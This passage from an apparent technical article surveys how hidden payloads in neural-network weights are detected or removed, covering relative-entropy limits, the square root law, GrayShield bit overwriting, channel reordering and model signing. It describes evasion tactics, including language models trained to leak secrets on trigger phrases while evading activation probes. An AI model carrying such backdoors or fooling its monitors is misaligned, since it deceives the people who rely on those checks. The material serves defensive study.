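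A cautious buyer checking one model can tolerate a much higher false-positive rate. At a rate of 5%, someone who checks ten clean models a year has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. At 1%, the chance is about 10%. Responding to an alarm may be easy, because the buyer can often download the model again from its original publisher or choose another one.

The buyer's alarm is still probably false if the model was picked at random from a hub. Other grounds for suspicion change this considerably. Suppose that one in 100 models with a similar background contains a payload, perhaps because they come from unknown accounts and differ from the published originals for no stated reason. A detector that catches 90% of payloads and flags 1% of clean models would then be right about

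0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 48%

of the time when it raises an alarm. The buyer can also measure the false-positive rate on clean models of the same format and family, which reduces mismatch. It takes 59 such models without a false alarm to support a claim of 5%, and 299 to support 1%.

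## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

An adaptive attacker knows which detector a defender will use and designs the payload to evade it. No published trial has tested a detector of low-order payloads against such an attacker, so existing accuracy figures apply to attackers who weren't trying to avoid detection. Theory partly fills this gap by establishing limits on what any detector can achieve, whatever the attacker knows. It also shows that a defender who has the original file can easily detect a payload that would be undetectable without it.

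### A limit on every detector

In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed measuring the security of a hiding method by how much it changes the probabilities of the objects it alters. Andrew Ker of the University of Oxford explains the result in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010). If P(x) and Q(x) are again the probabilities that a clean and an altered model contain the bits x, the relative entropy between them is

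D = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

It is measured in bits. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as they move apart.

A detector turns each model into a verdict, "flagged" or "not flagged". Doing so can't create a difference between clean and altered models that wasn't already there, so the relative entropy between the verdicts is at most D. For a detector that flags a share α of clean models and misses a share β of altered ones, this means

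α log₂(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α) / β) ≤ D

If the detector never raises a false alarm, α is zero and the formula reduces to

β ≥ 2^(−D)

At a relative entropy of 0.1 bit, a detector with no false alarms misses at least 2^(−0.1), or about 93%, of altered models. Allowing false alarms on 1% of clean models lowers that minimum only to about 90%. With no false alarms, the minimum is half at 1 bit and about one in a thousand at 10 bits.

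If D is zero, the detection rate has to equal the false-positive rate, so no detector does better than guessing.

The limit applies even if the defender has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the attacker hides data. Although a small D guarantees poor detection, detection can also be poor when D is large. For example, if one clean model in a million has a feature that altered models never have, D is infinite, but the feature is almost useless for finding payloads.

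An adaptive attacker doesn't necessarily need a small D, because the payload only has to pass the test the defender runs. A detector that only counts the 1s among the last bits will miss any payload with the usual share of 1s, even one that repeats the same pattern throughout the model. A better detector could still find the repeated pattern. A known detector may therefore fail because it is weak or because the weights contain too little evidence of a payload, and building a better detector helps only in the first case.

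### The square root law

Relative entropy adds up over independent parts of an object, so evidence too faint to notice in one weight can become clear in a large model. Ker shows how this limits the payload in a simplified object of n independent bits. Each bit of a clean object is 1 with probability p. The payload replaces about m bits at random positions, and each payload bit is 1 with probability q.

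On average, the payload changes the number of 1s by m(q − p), while chance alone typically changes it by about √(np(1 − p)). Counting the 1s therefore exposes the payload once m is large compared with √n. Ker also proves that if m is small compared with √n, every possible detector does badly in large objects.

For small payloads, the relative entropy is approximately

D ≈ m²(q − p)² / (2 ln 2 × np(1 − p))

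When hiding is imperfect, the safe payload grows with the square root of the object's size. This is called the square root law. Suppose that 60% of the clean bits are 1s, compared with half of the payload bits. In an object of one million bits, a payload of about 1,800 bits gives a relative entropy of 0.1 bit. In an object 100 times as large, the payload can be about 18,000 bits, only 10 times as many, for the same relative entropy.

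According to Ker, an experiment in 2004 first suggested that a cover's capacity grows more slowly than its size, and the first proof of a square root law followed in 2006. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and Fridrich tested the law on single images with three hiding methods and four detectors, and their results agreed closely with it. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich then extended the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before it, which are more like real images.

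*The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) describes the law as a robust rule of thumb. But in later experiments where the attacker could consult a detector while dividing data among tens of thousands of images, the safe payload grew faster than the square root of the number of images.

#### What the law means for weights

Comparing detectors by embedding rate can be misleading because, at a fixed rate, m, and therefore D, grows in proportion to n. A network with 10 million weights would provide 5,000 times as much evidence as one with 2,000 weights if both had the same payload rate and the same kind of low-order bits. Larger models should therefore be easier to check. In *Model X-Ray*, SRNet did worse on the larger networks, which suggests that it wasn't using most of the available evidence, although the payload and the architectures had also changed.

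The law describes how the safe payload grows, but the actual size of that payload also depends on the difference between p and q. In the last bits of ordinary float32 weights, this difference is so small that the law sets no practical limit in existing models. The difference matters much more in bfloat16, where the last bits are less evenly split between 0s and 1s.

### Would random bits make hiding perfect?

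If p and q are equal in Ker's simplified object, D is zero however long the payload is. The attacker can then fill every available bit, so the safe payload grows in proportion to the object's size. Weights would meet this condition if their clean low-order bits were exactly like independent fair coin flips, because an encrypted payload looks like coin flips too.

Ker asks how anyone could know that a real hiding system is perfect. For hiding in weights to be perfect, each low-order bit must be equally likely to be 0 or 1, and independent of the other bits and everything else in the file. If a file stores the same table of weights twice, the last bits of each copy may look random, but a payload in only one copy would be easy to find because the two copies would no longer match.

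Real weights also aren't perfectly random, since every mantissa bit is slightly imbalanced and format conversion can leave zeros. *Steganalysis of neural networks based on parameter statistical bias* reports that existing methods of hiding messages in networks inevitably bias the statistics of the parameters. If so, those methods are imperfect and the square root law should apply to them, but the bias could still be too small to detect in any existing model.

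Filler, Ker and Fridrich think that perfect hiding is unlikely ever to be possible in complex objects such as digital media, because neither side knows the exact distribution of clean objects. This argument is weaker for the last bits of float32 weights, because an attacker doesn't need to know the distribution of whole weights if the few bits being replaced are almost perfectly random. Uncertainty about clean models also makes detection harder, since a defender can't use an imbalance in the bits without knowing how much imbalance is normal.

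### Adaptive attackers and unfamiliar methods

Published detectors become less accurate as the payload moves into lower bits. Gilkarov and Dubin concluded from their first study that an attacker could avoid detection by using only the lowest bits, but would then have less room for data.

These experiments provide less evidence about payloads that are small because they occupy only a few weights. Gilkarov and Dubin repeated the malware until it filled every weight, and they acknowledge that real malware might leave some weights unchanged. For example, the smaller of the two files that Foundjem and colleagues used is 134 KB. Stored in the lowest 6 bits of each weight, it would occupy less than 2% of a network with 10 million weights. If the file were scattered at random, the square root law implies that it would provide about 1/3,000 as much evidence as a payload that filled the whole network.

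A detector may also face a hiding method that was not in its training data. This tests whether the detector generalizes, but the method may not have been designed to defeat it. The table separates this case from attacks designed to defeat the detector.

| Evaluation | What the detector examined | What changed after training | Did the attacker design against the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilkarov and Dubin, first study | Weights of small networks | Individual networks only | No |
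| Gilkarov and Dubin, *Model X-Ray* | Pictures made from weights | Architectures, payload and, in one test, the hiding method | No |
| Žeromskas and Medvedev | Groups of weights | Networks and hidden files | No |
| *Now You (Still) See Me* | Activations of language models | The models' training | Yes |

MaleficNet, the unfamiliar method in *Model X-Ray*, existed before the detector, so MaleficNet's designers can't have adapted it to that detector. Gilkarov and Dubin leave direct work on evasive methods to future research. *MEASER* reports that a published weight detector missed its payloads in language models, but that result also concerns an unfamiliar method.

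Foundjem and colleagues describe their attackers as adaptive, but no detector was involved. The attackers expected a defender to damage the payload in some unspecified way, so they added redundancy or rearranged the data to help it survive. Foundjem and colleagues also define a stronger attacker who knows the exact removal method but not its secret key. The five variants they ran do not include this attacker.

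Only *Now You (Still) See Me* tested attackers who trained against the detector. Its probes look for leaked secrets, so the results concern hidden behavior, not files hidden in low-order bits. All five models evaded the kind of probe they were trained against and a second kind that the researchers kept out of training.

The detector passed any model that looked normal at even one layer, which made evasion easier. The researchers chose this rule to limit false alarms, and they note that a defender could instead flag a model when any layer, or most layers, looked abnormal. That would probably have caught more of the altered models, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

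### What still favors the defender

#### A trusted original

Relative entropy depends on what the defender knows about the clean model. If the defender has never seen the model, its low-order bits could have almost any values, but a defender with an exact copy of the original knows what every bit should be.

Suppose that an attacker replaces m of those known bits with random payload bits. The chance that the payload happens to match all of them is 1/2^m, so

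D = log₂(1 / 2^(−m)) = m

If the defender has the original file, a 100-bit payload gives a relative entropy of 100 bits, whereas for the same payload in an unfamiliar float32 model it might be close to zero. Comparing the suspect file with the original reaches the theoretical limit of detection exactly. The comparison never flags an unchanged file, and it misses a payload only if every payload bit happens to match the bit it replaces. Knowing about this test doesn't help the attacker, because any change reveals the payload.

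A defender can compare short cryptographic fingerprints instead of whole files. The hard part is getting a trustworthy original, since an attacker who takes over a publisher's account may be able to replace both the model and its published fingerprint. Fine-tuned models are a bigger problem because their weights are supposed to differ from the base model's, but a partial comparison may still be possible. If the uploader says only the last layer was retrained, the other layers should match the base model bit for bit, unless someone has converted them to another format.

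Comparing a model's weights with the original necessarily reveals changed bits. Researchers haven't measured how often users of model hubs have a suitable original, or how many mismatches have an innocent cause.

#### A known numerical history

A defender without the original weights may still know what some of their bits should be. For example, weights converted from bfloat16 to float32 end in zeros. A random m-bit payload in those positions again gives a relative entropy of m bits, and the defender misses it only if every payload bit is 0.

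The square root law doesn't protect an attacker when the clean low-order bits are always zero, because the law relies on chance variation in those bits.

An attacker can lie about a model's history, for example by saying that it was fine-tuned after conversion, so the test is only as reliable as the defender's evidence for that history. Nobody has published a trial of the test as a payload detector. The case for it comes from arithmetic and from compression studies that found these patterns in real files.

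#### Secret and varied tests

Keeping the detector secret prevents an attacker from checking a payload against it in advance. But secrecy can help only if weights that carry a payload differ from clean ones. If D is close to zero, a secret detector will do no better than a public one.

The evidence suggests that keeping a detector secret may not help much. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, the attackers hadn't trained against the second kind of probe, so it was in effect a secret test, but it still missed all five models. Both probes tested for the same information in the same activations, so a very different secret test might have done better.

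Changing the test prompts improved detection. The original prompts varied in wording, and the researchers gradually replaced them with prompts built from a single sentence, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", in which only the topic changed. As the share of these prompts grew, both probes recovered more of the secret from the altered models, and all five became clearly distinguishable from their base models.

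The researchers argue that a model can hide a secret from the probes only by mixing it with incidental variation, such as differences in wording. They chose the new prompts, which use the same sentence every time, to remove much of that variation and make the secret easier to read. They also checked that the models still passed on their secrets with these prompts, since otherwise the test might have been detecting something else.

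Researchers have tested only this one of the defender's advantages against attackers who trained to beat the detector. Those attackers hadn't trained against the new prompts, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if they had.

Ker's work on groups of objects gives another reason to vary the tests. An attacker can divide a payload among many files, and a defender can combine the evidence from all of them. Ker treats this as a game and reports that it has no "pure" solution, meaning that neither side has a fixed strategy that is best whatever the other does. A model hub might therefore benefit from choosing its tests partly at random and examining all of an account's uploads together. In 2010 Ker knew of no good way to combine the results, and nobody seems to have tried this with model weights.

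#### The need to survive later processing

A payload is useful to the attacker only if it is still readable after a user downloads the model and prepares it for use. Format conversion, quantization and fine-tuning can all change the bits that hold the payload, and the attacker may not know which of these steps the user will take.

Making a payload more robust also tends to make it easier to detect. If the attacker stores every bit three times, m triples and D rises about ninefold, as long as the payload still occupies a small part of the model. Moving the payload to higher bits helps it survive rounding, but those bits are less random in clean weights, so D rises too.

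Researchers have tested whether redundancy helps a payload survive, but not whether it makes the payload easier to detect. Foundjem and colleagues found that redundancy didn't save payloads when the bits that held them were completely overwritten, and they didn't run a detector on the redundant versions. But payloads can survive ordinary processing. Gilkarov and Dubin describe MaleficNet as resilient to both fine-tuning and the removal of some weights, and cite that resilience as a reason to develop detectors instead of relying only on methods that damage the payload.

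## Does overwriting the low-order bits work better than detection?

Overwriting works better than detection for float32 models from untrusted sources. A defender who replaces every bit that could hold a payload doesn't need to know whether there is one, so false alarms don't matter and an attacker gains nothing by imitating clean bits. But overwriting removes payloads only from the bits the defender chooses, and it invalidates the file's signature and destroys evidence. The 16-bit formats that many large language models use also have far fewer bits that can be overwritten without harming the model.

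### Random bits and rounding

Some companies use content disarm and reconstruction, which rebuilds every document they receive without the parts that could carry malware, even if a scanner has found nothing. *Disarming Steganography Attacks Inside Neural Network Models* (Dubin, 2023) applied this method to the weights of seven image networks.

Dubin tried three treatments. The harshest replaced all 23 mantissa bits of each weight with random bits, a milder one replaced only 1, 5 or 10 bits, and the third quantized the weights to 8 bits. Dubin reports that the hidden malware was unrecoverable after each one.

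The harshest treatment also reduced the accuracy of five of the seven networks to below 14%, with ResNet101 falling from 76% to 4%. The other two treatments changed accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points in six networks. The seventh, VGG19, appeared to lose about 4 points, but the loss was the same whether Dubin replaced one bit or five, so the original accuracy figure probably came from a different version of the network.

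The mildest treatment broke the malware, but this is weaker evidence for overwriting than it seems. Suppose that a payload fills the lowest 12 bits of each weight and the defender randomizes only the last one. Half of the new bits will match the old ones by chance, so only about one payload bit in 24 will be wrong. That is enough to break a program, but an error-correcting code could repair the damage.

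*NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) confirmed that small changes to the weights don't stop MaleficNet, which protects its payload with an error-correcting code. Weak random noise left MaleficNet's signal unchanged, and noise strong enough to destroy the signal reduced the networks' accuracy to chance.

### Overwriting 19 bits of each weight

GrayShield, the defense that Foundjem and colleagues propose, replaces the lowest 19 bits with bits from a Gray code. A Gray code is a sequence of binary numbers in which each differs from the next by one bit, such as 00, 01, 11, 10. A secret key determines where the sequence starts in each table of weights.

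Foundjem and colleagues compared GrayShield with six other defenses on four Transformer models, two for text and two for images. They hid two malware files in the models, using one plain encoding and four that added redundancy or rearranged the data. After applying each defense, they counted the payload bits they could still read correctly.

GrayShield lowered the share of correct payload bits by 49.96 percentage points, from about 100% to about 50%. The worst result for an attacker is 50%, which is what guessing would give, because if every bit were wrong, the attacker could recover the whole payload by flipping them all.

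| Defense | Payload bits still correct | Change in accuracy, points | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrayShield | 50.0% | +0.10 | 0.05 s |
| Fixed pattern | 50.0% | −0.13 | 0.04 s |
| 8-bit quantization | 50.2% | −0.17 | 0.9 s |
| Fine-tuning | 54.5% | −0.45 | 13 s |
| Random noise | 61.8% | +0.04 | 0.6 s |
| Changing selected weights | 91.2% | −0.07 | 1.5 s |
| Flipping random bits | 98.3% | −0.02 | 2.6 s |

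These averages cover all five encodings but only four of the eight combinations of model and payload. Foundjem and colleagues completed all eight combinations with the plain encoding, where GrayShield's reduction was 49.72 points. The accuracy figures are rough because one answer out of 512 changes accuracy by 0.2 points.

Fine-tuning and noise came fairly close to 50%, but an attacker can still use what they leave behind. If a share a of the bits is correct and the errors are random, each stored bit still carries

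1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits of information. This is about 0.006 after fine-tuning and 0.04 after noise. In a large model, even 0.6% of the original capacity could hold a small file. The true figure may be higher, because a small change to a weight scrambles its lowest bits more thoroughly than the ones above them.

Quantization did much better, but it isn't guaranteed to remove every trace of a payload. A payload in the lowest 19 bits can change a weight by up to 6%, which can change the value that a large weight rounds to. Quantization can also activate a hidden behavior, so a defender who uses it has to test the quantized model.

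#### Is the Gray code necessary?

The fixed pattern, which writes the same bits throughout the model, did about as well as GrayShield. Foundjem and colleagues prefer GrayShield partly because its results varied less. The share of payload bits that GrayShield removed had a standard deviation of 0.66 points, compared with 3.25 for the fixed pattern.

This difference has little to do with security. A fixed pattern matches some payloads more often than others by chance, but anyone who reads the bits gets the same pattern whatever the payload was, so a match rate of 53% doesn't help the attacker.

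GrayShield also changed the overall distribution of the weights about 25 times less than the fixed pattern did. That could matter in a more sensitive model, but in these tests the two methods differed in accuracy by about one answer in 512.

### Why nothing of the payload remains

The proof that overwriting works is short. Let P be the payload and G the replacement bits. If the defender replaces every bit that the attacker's software will read, the software reads G. If the defender also chose G without using P, then for any payload p and any replacement g,

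Pr(software reads g | P = p) = Pr(G = g)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on p, so reading the overwritten bits reveals nothing about the payload. For example, if one model contains 1011 and another contains 0001, and the defender overwrites both with 0110, nobody can tell from the new bits which model originally contained which.

Error correction can't help the attacker, because it rebuilds missing data from what survives, and overwriting leaves none of the payload. The proof holds even if the attacker knows exactly what the defender will do. It doesn't require a Gray code or a secret key, and it also applies to setting all the bits to zero.

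This is a much stronger guarantee than any detector offers, because overwriting works equally well whether or not altered bits differ from clean ones.

#### The bits that the proof doesn't cover

The guarantee applies only to the bits the defender declared in advance. By default, GrayShield skips the embedding layers, which turn words into numbers, and the final classifier. This leaves out roughly 25 million of BERT's 110 million weights. A defender could include them, but Foundjem and colleagues didn't measure how this would affect accuracy.

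Overwriting is harder to use against payloads that reach the higher bits. Foundjem and colleagues chose a depth of 19 bits because they expect deeper payloads to cause noticeable damage. But in their tests, payloads 23 bits deep reduced accuracy by less than 1%, since the files filled only some of the weights. A defender doesn't know which weights those are and would have to overwrite all 23 bits of every weight, which ruined most of Dubin's networks.

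Foundjem and colleagues also exclude dangerous code elsewhere in the file, data hidden in its metadata, and payloads that someone inserts after the cleaning.

### Reordering the channels

A second kind of defense reorders the weights instead of changing their values. *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the order of a layer's channels is arbitrary. A channel is one of a layer's outputs, and each has its own group of weights.

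Suppose that a layer has three channels, A, B and C, and the defender stores them in the order C, A, B. The layer calculates the same three outputs in a different order, and an extra step puts them back before the next layer uses them. If P is the reordering, W the weights, b the constants that the layer adds and x the input, then

Wx + b = P⁻¹(PWx + Pb)

A layer's channels can be reordered without changing the network's answers, but software that reads the weights in their stored order then gets the payload's pieces in the wrong order. A layer with 64 channels has about 10^89 possible orders. Error-correcting codes can handle a limited number of wrong bits, but a shuffle puts nearly every piece in the wrong place. Reordering also moves the higher bits, which overwriting has to leave unchanged.

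Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested reordering, retraining and removing weights on five sizes of ResNet, an image classifier, with MaleficNet payloads of 100 to 10,240 bytes. Reordering made the payload unreadable in every network without reducing accuracy. Retraining did so in only one of 20 combinations of network and training time. Removing weights worked only when it also reduced the network's accuracy by at least a fifth.

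The extra steps made the networks 26% to 48% slower. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get around the defense with a hiding method that doesn't depend on the order of the weights. Unlike overwriting, reordering leaves the payload's bits in the file, so it works only if nobody can restore their order. *Find the Lady*, a study of ownership marks in networks, presents a method for restoring the order of shuffled neurons.

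#### Extending the method to language models

Gilkarov and Dubin avoided the slowdown by reordering the next layer's weights to match, so the outputs need no correction. Their method, NeuPerm, disrupted MaleficNet in four image networks and in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model. The image networks lost at most 0.002 points of accuracy. But in Llama, NeuPerm moved only about 60% of the weights, and they note that it can't protect against a payload that fits entirely in the weights that stayed in place.

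*Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* measured how often NeuPerm, which shuffles groups of weights, disrupts payloads in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. NeuPerm always disrupted payloads in the feed-forward layers, which make up most of the model, but never in the embeddings. In the attention layers, it disrupted a small MaleficNet payload 77% of the time. These layers have only four groups to shuffle, so a random order often leaves some of them in place.

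The study's own method, which moves every group of weights to a new position, disrupted every payload in the same tests. It can also remove data stored in the order of the weights, which a defense aimed at low-order bits is not designed to do.

Reordering changes a language model's output slightly because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In bfloat16, the reordered TinyLlama's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's about 98.7% of the time. With a mild form of 8-bit quantization, the match rate was 97.6%. In float32, the reordered model's most likely token always matched.

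### What does it cost to clean every model?

Running time is GrayShield's least serious drawback. It grows in proportion to the number of weights, so processing a model with 8 billion float32 weights would take about five seconds on similar hardware, plus the time to read and write the file.

#### Checksums and signatures

Overwriting or reordering the weights of a signed model invalidates its signature, so a signature check can't distinguish a cleaned model from one that an attacker has altered. In the model-signing standard from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, the signature covers a list of the cryptographic hashes of all the model's files. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. NVIDIA uses this standard to sign each version of its models.

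This conflicts with official advice. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) is joint government guidance on the risks of using outside models and data. It lists malware embedded in weights as a risk and recommends hashes, signatures and a registry of verified model versions, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

A defender can reduce the conflict by checking the signature first. Gilkarov and Dubin, in *AI-MTD*, propose a system that does this and cleans only models that lack their protection. It raised an alert for all 129 altered models in their test, but any working hash check should do the same, so the result shows mainly that their software works. A valid signature shows only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, so it would still be valid if the publisher's copy already contained a payload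 when it was signed.

If cleaning is necessary, the defender can record the original file's hash and sign the new file. Overwriting the low-order bits with a published pattern instead of random bits lets anyone with the original repeat the process and check that the result is identical.

Cleaning can also damage marks that owners put in weights to prove a model is theirs. Yakushev, Abud and colleagues (2026) treat reordering as an attack on such marks and propose a way to make them more robust.

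#### 16-bit and quantized models

GrayShield's tests covered only float32, where 19 of the 23 mantissa bits were expendable. By the earlier estimate, a bfloat16 model can spare only about 3 of its 7. The proof still holds for whichever bits the defender replaces, but nobody has tested how much accuracy a bfloat16 model would lose. The defender also has little margin for error, since overwriting one bit too many could damage the model and one too few could leave room for a payload.

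Foundjem and colleagues calculate that an 8-bit quantized weight could hold up to 2 hidden bits. Overwriting those would leave the model 6 bits per weight, and a 4-bit model would have even fewer bits to spare.

Compared with float32, bfloat16 leaves less room for overwriting but should give a statistical test a better chance.

#### Hidden behaviors

Overwriting and reordering are meant to leave the model's behavior unchanged, so they will usually preserve a hidden behavior too. A model whose higher bits make it leak passwords when given a secret phrase will probably still leak them after GrayShield replaces the lowest 19 bits. Gilkarov and Dubin exclude such behaviors from *AI-MTD* because they concern what the model does, not whether someone has altered the file. A cleaned model therefore needs the same behavioral tests as any other.

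### When is detection still useful?

Overwriting a payload doesn't show who put it there. A hub that silently cleans every upload could leave a malicious account open and miss the chance to warn people who downloaded the model earlier. Signatures can help trace the source, but only after someone discovers that the model is malicious. Google (2023) points out that a tampered model will either fail the signature check or lead back to the person who signed it.

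Investigators also need the payload to identify the malware and look for it in other models. Overwriting the bits destroys this evidence unless someone has kept the original file. A hub could store the originals where nobody can run them, give users the cleaned versions, and test the originals later with slower methods.

Detection is also the only option for models that a user isn't allowed to change, for example because a regulator or customer has approved that exact file. For other models, a hub could combine the two approaches by cleaning the files that a detector flags instead of blocking them. A false alarm would then invalidate any signature from the publisher and perhaps reduce accuracy a little, so the hub could tolerate a much higher false-positive rate. Payloads that the detector missed would still get through, which is the main argument for cleaning every unsigned float32 model.
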